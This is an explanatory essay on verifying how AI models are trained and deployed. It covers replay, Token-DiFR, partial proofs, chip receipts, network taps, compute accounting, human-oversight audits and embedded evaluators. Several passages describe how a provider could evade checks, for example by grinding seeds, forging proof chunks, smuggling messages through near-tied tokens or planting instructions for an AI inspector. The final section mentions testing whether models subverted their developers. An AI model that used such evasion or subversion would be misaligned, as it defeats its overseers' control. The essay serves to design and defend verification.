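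Baker and colleagues designed their proposal to cover both development and deployment. They call either one "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months, a threshold chosen to keep up with the most advanced models. A much lower threshold would bring ordinary people's computers into the regime. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a Verifier tracking how every group of a few dozen AI chips was used would also have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards.

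They acknowledge that their methods don't necessarily verify rules on small deployments of advanced models, and that it isn't clear a deployment has to be large to be dangerous. An intruder looking for a way into one hospital's computers doesn't need thousands of chips. Neither does a housing office that uses about eight chip-days a year. Even 1,000 chips running for two months would amount to 60,000 chip-days.

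A small violation can also occur within a large deployment. Baker and colleagues mention this limit for training data. Their scope includes a rule that applies to 90 per cent of a model's data, but may not include one that applies to all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little computation. A rule that a person must approve every decision made with a mass-market service would have the same problem. The Verifier might account for nearly all of the service's chips and still miss the few thousand decisions that nobody reviewed.

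Baker and colleagues examine six groups of methods and think two might work for small deployments: security features built into the chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. The weights would have to stay encrypted so that only monitored chips could run them, and the Verifier would have to know about every use.

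## What can be verified about a model while it is running

A strong reply to the argument so far is that a Verifier could check each use of a model much as it would check a segment of a training run, since each use is also a computation with a definite input and result. The operator would record the weights, configuration, input and output of each use, and commit to the records by publishing their hashes. The Verifier would then rerun the model on a sample of the records and compare the results. Unlike training evidence, this evidence would cover the configuration c and the input x in the formula y = F(W, c, x).

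Baker and colleagues propose this method for large deployments. They don't think sending test questions to a company's public service would be enough, because the company might recognise the questions and might also have deployments that the public never sees, such as a disinformation operation.

### Why the same question can get different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same question, even when the operator has turned off deliberate randomness. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large language model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs. Repeating an answer should still be easier than repeating training, because the weights stay the same.

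The differences come from rounding. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. To save time, a service processes many customers' requests in a batch, and its software chooses the order of addition based on the batch's size. The housing model's calculation can therefore differ slightly between busy and quiet times. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that two runs of the same request commonly agree for hundreds of tokens, but once a single token differs, the rest of the text soon diverges.

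An operator can force the software to add numbers in the same order every time, but this slows the service. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, the system produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their system instead generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size and discards any tokens that don't match. The extra computation depends on how many requests need repeatable answers.

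Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition and find a fairly simple remedy for each. For example, an operator can convert the weights to whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for rival states, favours leaving the operator's arithmetic mostly unchanged. The operator would log its hardware, its software versions and the size of each batch, and the Verifier would imitate the original arithmetic in software. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the log can be short. The author has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed.

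### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a test that tolerates small rounding differences. It relies on how most language-model software chooses tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature controls how much the noise affects the choice. Anyone who knows the random seed can reproduce the noise exactly, so rounding is the only legitimate reason for two runs to differ.

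1. The provider and the Verifier agree on the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed.
2. The provider generates its answer in the usual way.
3. The Verifier feeds the question and the whole claimed answer into a trusted copy of the model. This gives the scores at every position at once, with three to five times the throughput of generating the text.
4. The Verifier recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token it would have chosen at each position, given the tokens that came before it in the provider's answer.
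5. It measures how far the provider's token falls short of its own choice.
6. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold taken from honest runs.

If t* is the provider's token and t̂ is the Verifier's, the gap is

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

where ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. Suppose that the housing model scores "grant" at 2.0 and "refuse" at 1.7, and that the noise is 0.1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.6, so an honest run returns "refuse" and has a gap of 0. A supplier that reported "grant" would have a gap of 0.5. If the totals had been 2.600 and 2.599, rounding alone could have changed the answer, but the gap would have been only 0.001.

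Because the Verifier follows the provider's text, an early mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen faulty batch a worse result than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When a provider had secretly quantised the model to 4 bits per weight, 300 tokens of output, or a few paragraphs, were enough for an AUC above 0.999.

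Smaller changes are harder to detect. For one of the two models in the main comparison, honest providers using different chips varied so much that the test had trouble detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The test worked much better when the Verifier used the same type of chip as the provider.

#### A faster test that establishes less

In a second version, Activation-DiFR, the provider also sends short summaries of the model's internal activity. This reduces the text needed to detect 4-bit quantisation from 300 tokens to 2. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the summaries show only that the text and the internal activity match. A provider could write any answer it liked, run the correct model over it and send valid summaries. The two-token test is therefore good at detecting the wrong weights, but it can't show that the model produced the answer.

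Token-DiFR tests how the provider chose its words, but mainly across a whole service. If the provider changed only one word, from "grant" to "refuse", the resulting large gap could disappear in an average over hundreds of tokens. The Token-DiFR paper also describes scoring methods that give rare, large gaps more weight. Exact replay would expose the change immediately, which is a good reason to prefer it when one word decides whether a family keeps its home.

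A supplier that could choose the seed after reading the application could try different seeds until the model returned "refuse", then submit an accurate record of the last attempt. To prevent this, someone else has to set the seed, or a fixed rule has to derive it from the request. With that precaution and a trusted copy of the weights, a Verifier can reliably identify the weights and check whether they produce the recorded output.

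### Proofs for a Verifier without the weights

Many customers have no copy of the weights. A provider could in principle send them a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, but such proofs need a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days.

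In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduce the work by having the provider prove only part of each computation. They divide a model's run into chunks, roughly two per layer, and the provider commits to the numbers passed between chunks. A random draw then selects some chunks, and the provider must prove that each one turned its inputs into its outputs correctly. The provider must always prove the chunks that take in the question and give out the answer.

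With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of the 47 chunks took 22 per cent of the time needed to prove them all. The time depends much more on the number of weights than on the length of the text. Doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Lim and Yong could therefore prove 12 requests together in 182 seconds, less than a sixth of the time for 12 separate proofs.

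They also tested Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, using a computer with 2 terabytes of memory. Proving 5 of the 163 chunks took about 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. This is impressive for a model of that size, but the guarantee is weak. Two of the five chunks are always the first and last, so a single false chunk among the other 161 has a 3 in 161 chance of being selected, or about 1.9 per cent. A provider that cheated once would probably go undetected, and it would take 160 separate audits to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one that cheated in the same way every time.

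The draw must also come from outside the provider. If the provider can calculate from its own commitments which chunks the draw will select, it can alter the false numbers slightly and try again until the draw misses them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2, so a forgery that a fair draw would catch 99 times out of 100 would escape detection after about 1.25 seconds on average. Baker and colleagues describe a similar weakness in schemes where a record's hash determines whether the operator keeps it for inspection.

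#### What the proof is about

The system by Lim and Yong proves only what a converted version of a model computed, using arithmetic that suits the proof. The converted version chose the same next token as the original only about 85 per cent of the time. Lim and Yong warn that proving a replay of the converted version is not evidence that an earlier run of the original took place. A supplier could answer a customer with a fast, ordinary model and prove a different computation afterwards. To rule this out, the customer would have to accept only the answer named in the proof.

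The proof shows that a particular set of weights produced the answer, but someone still has to confirm that those weights are the model the customer paid for. The provenance tests described earlier can help with that.

### Putting the configuration in the record

Replay can also expose false claims about the configuration. An operator's instructions reach the model as part of its input text. If the housing supplier added "refuse in doubtful cases" and left the line out of its records, the Verifier would run the model on the wrong text, and the results would often fail to match. Replay can also expose an undeclared change in temperature if the change is large enough.

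The Verifier also has to inspect the code surrounding the model. Baker and colleagues describe a Prover whose code switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Rerunning that code would reproduce the switch exactly, so the run would pass. They suggest stating many safeguards as rules about inputs and outputs, such as a rule that a filter must block certain requests. The Verifier could then run the required filter on the recorded text and check whether any forbidden request got through.

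Tools cause a different problem. Suppose the housing software looks up each applicant's income in a tax register and passes the figure to the model. The register may have changed by the time of the inspection, so the record needs to include the figure the model received. But if the supplier's software passed on the wrong figure, the replay would still confirm that the model returned "refuse" when given that figure. The replay couldn't show that the figure came from the register unless the register had signed it.

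A Verifier can therefore check the configuration as far as the committed record describes it. Some permissions lie outside that record because they govern what other software does after the model has finished. For example, a setting in the office's case-management system may determine whether the model's output of "refuse" takes effect automatically or is held for an officer. Changing that setting wouldn't alter the model's computation.

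### Making the records add up

Replaying a sample tests whether the records are correct, but not whether they are complete. To find unlogged work, such as the disability claims in the earlier example, the Verifier needs information about everything the chips did.

#### Receipts from the chips

A receipt is a signed record that a particular computation ran on particular hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI chips could issue receipts by using secure boot, a feature that prevents a chip from starting with unapproved control software. The operator would declare where in memory the weights and input are, the approved software would check the declaration, and the chip would sign a statement linking the weights and input to the output. Each chip could also number its receipts using a counter that nobody can turn back. If the counter had reached 9,000 and the operator handed over 8,990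 receipts, the Verifier would know that ten were missing.

The receipts are only as trustworthy as the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that people found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers typically can't repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

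*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a second, simpler processor between each AI chip and the outside world. This processor could read all the data and instructions going in and out, and sign claims about them. A sealed enclosure would hold both processors and erase the signing key if anyone tried to break in. The design would be public so that rival states could examine it. It would need several years of engineering work, and early versions might have to compromise on security.

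#### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps can work with existing AI chips, but they would have to copy an enormous amount of data. Baker and colleagues estimate that connections between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Connections between individual chips carry far more.

The low-trust draft proposes placing taps around groups of a few hundred chips, which avoids most of this traffic because the chips' exchanges with one another stay inside the group. Questions and answers still have to cross the boundary. As in the earlier proposal for hashing a data centre's traffic, the Verifier receives only hashes, and the operator has to account for the data behind them.

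Exact replay also matters because an operator could smuggle out information through small mismatches that the Verifier accepts as rounding errors. For example, the operator could spell out a hidden message by choosing between two almost equally likely tokens. Baker and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem to show from tapped data that a group of chips ran only the declared code.

#### Accounting for the chips' time

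Compute accounting compares the work that an operator declares with the amount its chips could have done. In one version, the Verifier uses

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

where efficiency is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the declared work. Suppose that an operator runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. It declares 7 trillion tokens from a model with 70 billion weights, which takes about 9.8 × 10^23 operations, and the Verifier confirms this by replaying a sample. An H100 can theoretically do 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour.

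| Efficiency assumed by the Verifier | Chip-hours accounted for | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 681,000 | about 39,000 (5%) |
| 50% | about 544,000 | about 176,000 (24%) |

The Verifier has to assume a high efficiency, because an operator that worked faster than expected could use the saved time for something else. But an honest operator that reached only 40 per cent would then seem to be hiding a quarter of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues report efficiencies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, chips and software. They suggest estimating what the best operators achieve in practice and helping slower ones reach it. Sensors that measure electricity use could narrow the range further, since different kinds of work draw power in different patterns.

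Operators can also inflate their declarations by counting the same work twice or by declaring answers they could predict without running the model. Even the smaller gap in the table, about 1,600 chip-days, would be more than enough to run small deployments like the housing office's.

The Verifier can also try to leave no room for a hidden model by filling a machine's memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces and timing the replies. If the machine had secretly kept something else in memory, it would have to fetch some of the random data from somewhere slower. The low-trust draft estimates that it would take tens of minutes to fill the fast memory of a group of chips and hours to fill the group's drives. It adds that, at the time of writing, there was no known demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from that of a neighboring server.

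These methods might eventually show that the declared records are complete for the chips inside a monitored facility, but they provide no information about a copy of the weights on a computer elsewhere.

### Tying weights to approved machines

Encryption can make copies of the model elsewhere useless. In what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls controlled deployment, the weights stay encrypted whenever they leave a protected device, and only certain other devices have the key. Those devices could block the model from running without particular safeguards. Every use would then require a machine that the Verifier knows about.

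Harack and colleagues consider similar ways to pair an encrypted model with particular devices. They also list registers of approved models and licences to run a specific model among possible mechanisms. A licence can expire, so an operator that stopped cooperating would eventually be unable to use the model. The chips in the flexible-guarantee design could similarly stop working unless they received a software update about every three months.

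Such controls give a lot of power to whoever issues the licences and updates. A hostile government could refuse to renew them and shut down another country's AI services. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. It might also be possible to let the Verifier see all licence requests but not refuse them.

The restriction has to be in place from the beginning, because encrypting a model does not affect copies that people have already downloaded or stolen. It therefore cannot work for models with published weights.

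Restricting which hardware can run a model can sometimes substitute for a rule about what the model is used for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a state that wants to show it isn't secretly building its civilian models into military systems. It could restrict the models to devices in known civilian data centres. This would keep them out of a drone that has to operate without a connection. But an army office could still send the models questions over the internet, and the devices would record only that an approved model ran in an approved place.

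### What states could verify, and when

Harack and colleagues assessed in 2025 how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, both immediately and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

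The "yes" for data centres depends on states investing in purpose-built verification hardware inside the data centres and in a shared data centre for confidential tests, much like Shavit's trusted cluster. Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification would be. They assumed, for example, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, and that treaties may have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies.

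Models in weapons are harder to verify because weapons move around and contain secrets that armies don't want to show inspectors. Even if a drone had a trustworthy chip that could report on its software, someone might swap out the chip during a war, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes preventing this as a very difficult problem.

Trials so far have covered only parts of such a system, and none has tried to account for everything an operator did with a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software. According to Baker and colleagues, the pilot used the security features of existing chips to run safety evaluations confidentially. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to spot-check whether outside companies were running a small Llama model correctly, and published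 software that lets others do the same. The engineering firm Amodo Design has been studying network taps and has begun experiments with filling memory.

### Permitted models in prohibited uses

The low-trust draft aims to verify what models are used for as well as what computations are run. Its sample rules would allow operators to run only approved models, and would ban uses such as fraud, covert influence campaigns and helping unapproved users with chemical or biological weapons. It describes using a permitted model for a prohibited purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to catch this could also catch unapproved models and secret training. But a system could be excellent at finding secret training runs and still miss a fraud committed with an approved model.

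An audit under this design would work as follows:

1. Taps hash all traffic crossing the boundary, and both sides keep the hashes.
2. The Verifier chooses some of the hashes, and the Prover loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
3. At least three independent machines, trusted respectively by the Prover, the Verifier and a third party, check the data against the hashes and have the model's run repeated.
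4. They screen the reconstructed text for signs of a banned use.
5. They compare their findings and release only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as the hashes of suspicious records.

The machines can hand the heavy computation in step 3 to fast, untrusted chips. They give those chips the input but not the Prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip couldn't fake a result to match it.

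Step 4 differs from the others because, as the author acknowledges, deciding whether a text is evidence of a banned use requires judgement, whereas software can mechanically check whether a model is on the approved list. AI models could do some of this reading. Anthropic already has a tool, Clio, that summarises how customers use its models and can detect coordinated misuse, although the company deliberately doesn't connect its results to automatic penalties. People would try to deceive an AI inspector, possibly by hiding instructions to it in the text it reads. But the Verifier could screen old records again with better software, and an operator can't predict what future software will detect.

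Better screening would help when the text reveals the purpose. A request to write 10,000 messages from invented voters is fairly clear evidence of an influence campaign. But neither a human nor a model inspector could tell from the text whether an office used the error scores mentioned earlier to help applicants or to investigate them.

If the ministry installed the whole system at the supplier's data centre, it could expect to notice if the supplier regularly substituted a smaller model, edited the answers or added instructions. Disability claims processed on the same chips would leave traffic that the supplier had to explain. The records for offices A and B would still match, because each record would end when the word "refuse" left the data centre.

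## Why a verified computation does not show who decides

Suppose receipts and network taps worked perfectly and gave the ministry a complete, authentic log of the housing model's inputs and outputs. The ministry could then determine which weights ran, in which configuration, and whether they produced each recorded result. It still wouldn't know what the office wanted the results for or who made the final decisions.

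### What a complete log leaves out

A log of this kind ends when the model returns its result. Two offices might run the same model to rank the same 200 tenants by how likely they are to fall behind with their rent. One office might then phone all 200 to offer advice, while the other moves them to the bottom of the waiting list for a better flat. The two logs would match. The purpose of a run often leaves traces, but they would be in files unrelated to the model, here the offices' phone records and waiting lists.

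The log also can't show how much the model's output influenced the decision. One officer might decide a case from the paper file and run the model afterwards because the software won't close the case without an output. Another might see "refuse" on the screen and never open the file. The input, output and final decision are the same if both officers refuse the application.

It isn't always clear what counts as a decision either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring process in which software extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final choice. Suppose 500 people apply and the shortlist has ten names. A person decided whom to hire, but perhaps nobody considered the 490 applicants the software left out. A rule that "a person must make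 each final decision" would have to specify whether leaving someone off a shortlist is a decision.

### One log, three explanations

Imagine a third office, C, which is much larger than A and B and handles 10,000 cases a week. Its records show that officers confirmed the model's result in 9,900 of them and changed it in 100. At least three accounts fit these figures:

- Careful review: officers read every file, and the model is seldom wrong.
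- Routine approval: officers glance at each result and change only those that look odd.
- Automatic confirmation: the software enters the confirmations itself, and staff reopen only the 100 cases in which an applicant complains.

If officers never change a correct result by mistake, then

changes = cases × model's error rate × share of errors that officers catch

Officers who catch 80 per cent of errors would make 100 changes if the model got 125 cases wrong, an error rate of 1.25 per cent. Officers who catch only 15 per cent would also make 100 changes if the model got 667 cases wrong, an error rate of 6.7 per cent. The first group would leave 25 wrong decisions uncorrected each week and the second 567. Nobody could tell the two groups apart from the log, because it contains the model's answers but not the correct ones.

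Staffing figures help more. If office C has five officers who each work 35 hours a week, then

time per case = (5 × 35 × 3,600 seconds) / 10,000 = 63 seconds

That doesn't account for breaks, phone calls or the extra work on cases the officers change. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the office would need 48 officers, and the five it has could read only about 1,050 files a week. This is strong evidence that officers don't carefully review every case, but the ministry would have to look at some files to check the ten-minute assumption, since a minute may be enough for a single page. The calculation doesn't distinguish routine approval from automatic confirmation. It also relies on the staff rota, which no record of the computation would include.

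### Planting errors for officers to find

The ministry could test the officers with closed test cases, which are fictional applications that staff can't tell from real ones and whose correct result the ministry knows. In each, the model makes an error that anyone who read the file would notice, such as treating a weekly rent as a monthly one. A Verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can find these cases without tampering with the model, by trying fictional files until it has enough that the model gets wrong, and the log stays accurate.

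Suppose the ministry slips 100 such cases into one week's work, and the three ways of working catch errors at the rates assumed above.

| How office C works | Planted errors caught, on average | Range to expect 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 80 | 72 to 88 |
| Routine approval | 15 | 8 to 22 |
| Automatic confirmation | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the applicants in the test cases are fictional and won't complain. The ranges don't overlap, so test cases making up 1 per cent of a week's work would be enough to tell the three apart. With only 20 test cases, officers who approve routinely would have about a 4 per cent chance of catching none, and the ministry might mistake them for software.

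Results in between are harder to interpret. If the office caught 41 errors, two of the officers might be reading carefully while the other three approve routinely, so the ministry would want to know who handled each case. Staff might also spot a fictional applicant who has no history in other registers, and a manager who heard about the test could bring in extra people that week. Even a good score shows only that officers notice plain mistakes, not that they use good judgement in difficult cases.

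### A signature for every decision

An obvious objection is that the ministry's rule is badly written. The ministry could replace "a person must make each final decision" with a rule about data: the software may not send a refusal or a payment unless an officer has signed that particular case. Each officer would use a secret key, perhaps on a card, to sign a hash of the file, the model's result and the decision. Checking these signatures is mechanical, like checking the hashes of a training transcript.

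This would be an improvement. The ministry could compare the number of letters and payments with the number of signatures, and any action without a signature would be a violation. Office B could no longer confirm a whole batch at once. To restore automatic confirmation, its manager would have to persuade officers to hand over their cards, which involves more people than changing a setting and looks much worse if discovered. Each signature would also identify an officer the ministry could question, and officers may hesitate to sign decisions they haven't examined.

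But signing takes far less time than reading. At five seconds a case, the officers in office C could sign all 10,000 in about 14 hours, or less than three hours each out of a 35-hour week. Every signature would be genuine. If the ministry set a minimum time between signatures, officers could leave the file open while they did something else, and if it demanded written reasons, a language model could write them.

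Requiring officers to record their own decision before they see the model's would give better evidence, because agreement would then come from two separate judgements. It would also remove most of the saving that led the office to use the model. Doing this for a random 5 per cent of cases would mean 500 cases a week at 10 minutes each, or about 83 hours, almost half of the five officers' time. The ministry would also need some assurance that officers couldn't look up the model's answer first.

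A signature doesn't show whether the officer was free to disagree, either. Suppose officers can confirm a result on their own but need a supervisor's permission to change one, and the office counts changes against them in their annual review. They have formal authority over every case, but they also have good reason to confirm every result.

How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to make a named person answerable for each decision, the signature is most of the evidence the ministry needs. Doctors sign prescriptions on much the same basis. If the rule is meant to ensure that someone actually considers each applicant's circumstances, the ministry needs evidence about how the officers work.

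### What the EU's AI Act asks of the people in charge

European law already has duties of this kind for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Punzi and colleagues note that software for screening job applicants falls in this class. The housing model probably would too, since the class also includes systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits.

Article 14 of the Act requires systems to be built so that people can understand their limits, intervene and override their results. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the article into seven checks. An assessor would confirm, for example, that an operator can take control at any time, that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements, and that tamper-evident logs record what the system does. The paper sorts all its checks into controls, which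 examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, whereas the checks for technical robustness include stress tests and simulated attacks.

Office B might well pass the checks on oversight, because its clerk can reject a batch, the manager can document that power, and the log can be perfect. The checks usefully show that a person could intervene, but an office where nobody ever does would also pass. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that their list is exhaustive, and planted errors would be a natural test to add.

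Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor how the system operates and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties come closer to what separates office A from office B. An inspector could reasonably ask whether five officers with 63 seconds a case have the support they need, although the article sets no minimum time. The duties aren't yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

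Deployers also depend on what the developer tells them. Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model, and find that gaps in the technical information passed along the supply chain may make it hard for the deployer to oversee the system. Evidence about training can help here. For example, an officer who knows that the model was trained on few applications from self-employed people can check those applications more carefully.

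### Looking at the organisation

Kalkar and colleagues divide the evidence about an AI system into upstream information, which the developer holds, and downstream information about deployment and use. Downstream information includes logs, complaints, records of how staff oversee the system, and interviews with those staff. Much of it stays with the organisation using the model, and often nobody collects it.

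Their paper is about independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would assess AI systems under licence. Such a body can't assess a system from the model alone, because an assessor has to visit the employer to learn whether the model screens job applicants or only drafts emails. Kalkar and colleagues want the assessor to write down the question, the intended use and the evidence required before testing begins. If the organisation being assessed can't or won't provide that evidence, "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that nobody gains by withholding it.

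Even a willing office may be unable to answer questions about a system it uses. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer to retrieve data from its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete data on time, which hindered later audits. They therefore propose requiring developers to share information with whoever assesses a deployed system.

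US law so far mostly doesn't address who makes the decisions once an AI system is in use. California passed a framework for designating verification organisations in September 2026, but no developer or deployer has to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits, but only for catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot scheme covers AI systems in use but is voluntary. A benefits office could comply with all three laws without anyone asking who reads the files.

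In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a method for assessing an organisation from outside. They borrow a distinction from accounting, where an audit compares records with the activities they describe and an assurance review also examines how people produce those records. Their assessor sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interviews everyone from leaders to users, and scores the organisation's practices and results against a rubric. They tried the method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. Six outside experts gave broadly favourable opinions of the method. This is early evidence, mostly from researchers applying their own method, and Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that good procedures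 cause good outcomes.

An interviewer at office C could ask each officer to describe the last result they changed, how they noticed the error and what happened next. Officers who read files should find this easy to answer. Comparing the answers with the log would make the log more useful.

### Relying on people to talk

Baker and colleagues call these methods personnel-based verification, and count whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as three of their six layers of verification. All three depend on large groups finding it hard to keep secrets. They need no new technology, so states could introduce them at short notice. They can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, because tampering with the chips involves people who could reveal it.

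One of their suggestions suits the housing case well. A Verifier would show employees some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet them regularly in person. The ministry could show each officer the statement "an officer reads every file before deciding" and ask whether it is true. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage honest answers.

The number of people who know about a violation makes a large difference. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft. Suppose that each person who knows of a violation has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. Then

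if all 287 know, chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.98^287 ≈ 99.7%

if 3 know, chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 6%

Office B needs only the manager, the clerk and whoever set up the software. A large company can also restrict a secret to a few trusted staff, which is why Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how reliable these methods are. People who work closely together also aren't independent, since they may all stay silent for the same reason, such as fear of their manager.

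Baker and colleagues warn that personnel-based methods will weaken as AI takes over more of the work of developing and running models. Breaking a rule that requires human approval also removes witnesses, because an office that stops using officers to review cases soon has no officers to interview. The staff who maintain the software remain, though, and someone may still remember how the office used to work.

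Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the Prover's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. Using intelligence agencies may be realistic for a secret military programme but would be absurd for a housing office. Even between states, it is more adversarial than the other methods and harder for third parties to check.

People can also lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders, or fear that they will. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Staff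 who believe the employees' account are less likely to talk to outsiders, whether or not it is true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing an outsider in the organisation reduces this dependence on staff who volunteer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who would follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, speak to staff and verify that it keeps its safety commitments.

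Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason that applies to deployment generally. A model's risk often depends on the working practices of the company that runs it, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments and how it responds when they find something. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. The argument is still sound, and office B illustrates it.

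The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites people who told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

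| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, others on request |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

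METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as a way to narrow the gap between what the company and outsiders know about its systems. The team has company hardware and office space, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted.

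OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. One condition limits the use of interviews as evidence. If an engineer said that nobody reads a certain kind of alert, Apollo couldn't publish that unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo could establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

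Critics also object to the restrictions on contact. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a reposted NPR report. This rules out the confidential contact that Baker and colleagues want for whistleblowers. A safety researcher quoted in the report adds that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

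#### Where the evaluators sit

All of these evaluators work at companies that develop models, where they can examine deployment because the developers also use their own models. Before the pledges, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had drawn on confidential information about how several companies used and monitored AI internally, though the companies approved what METR could disclose. One of the claims Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

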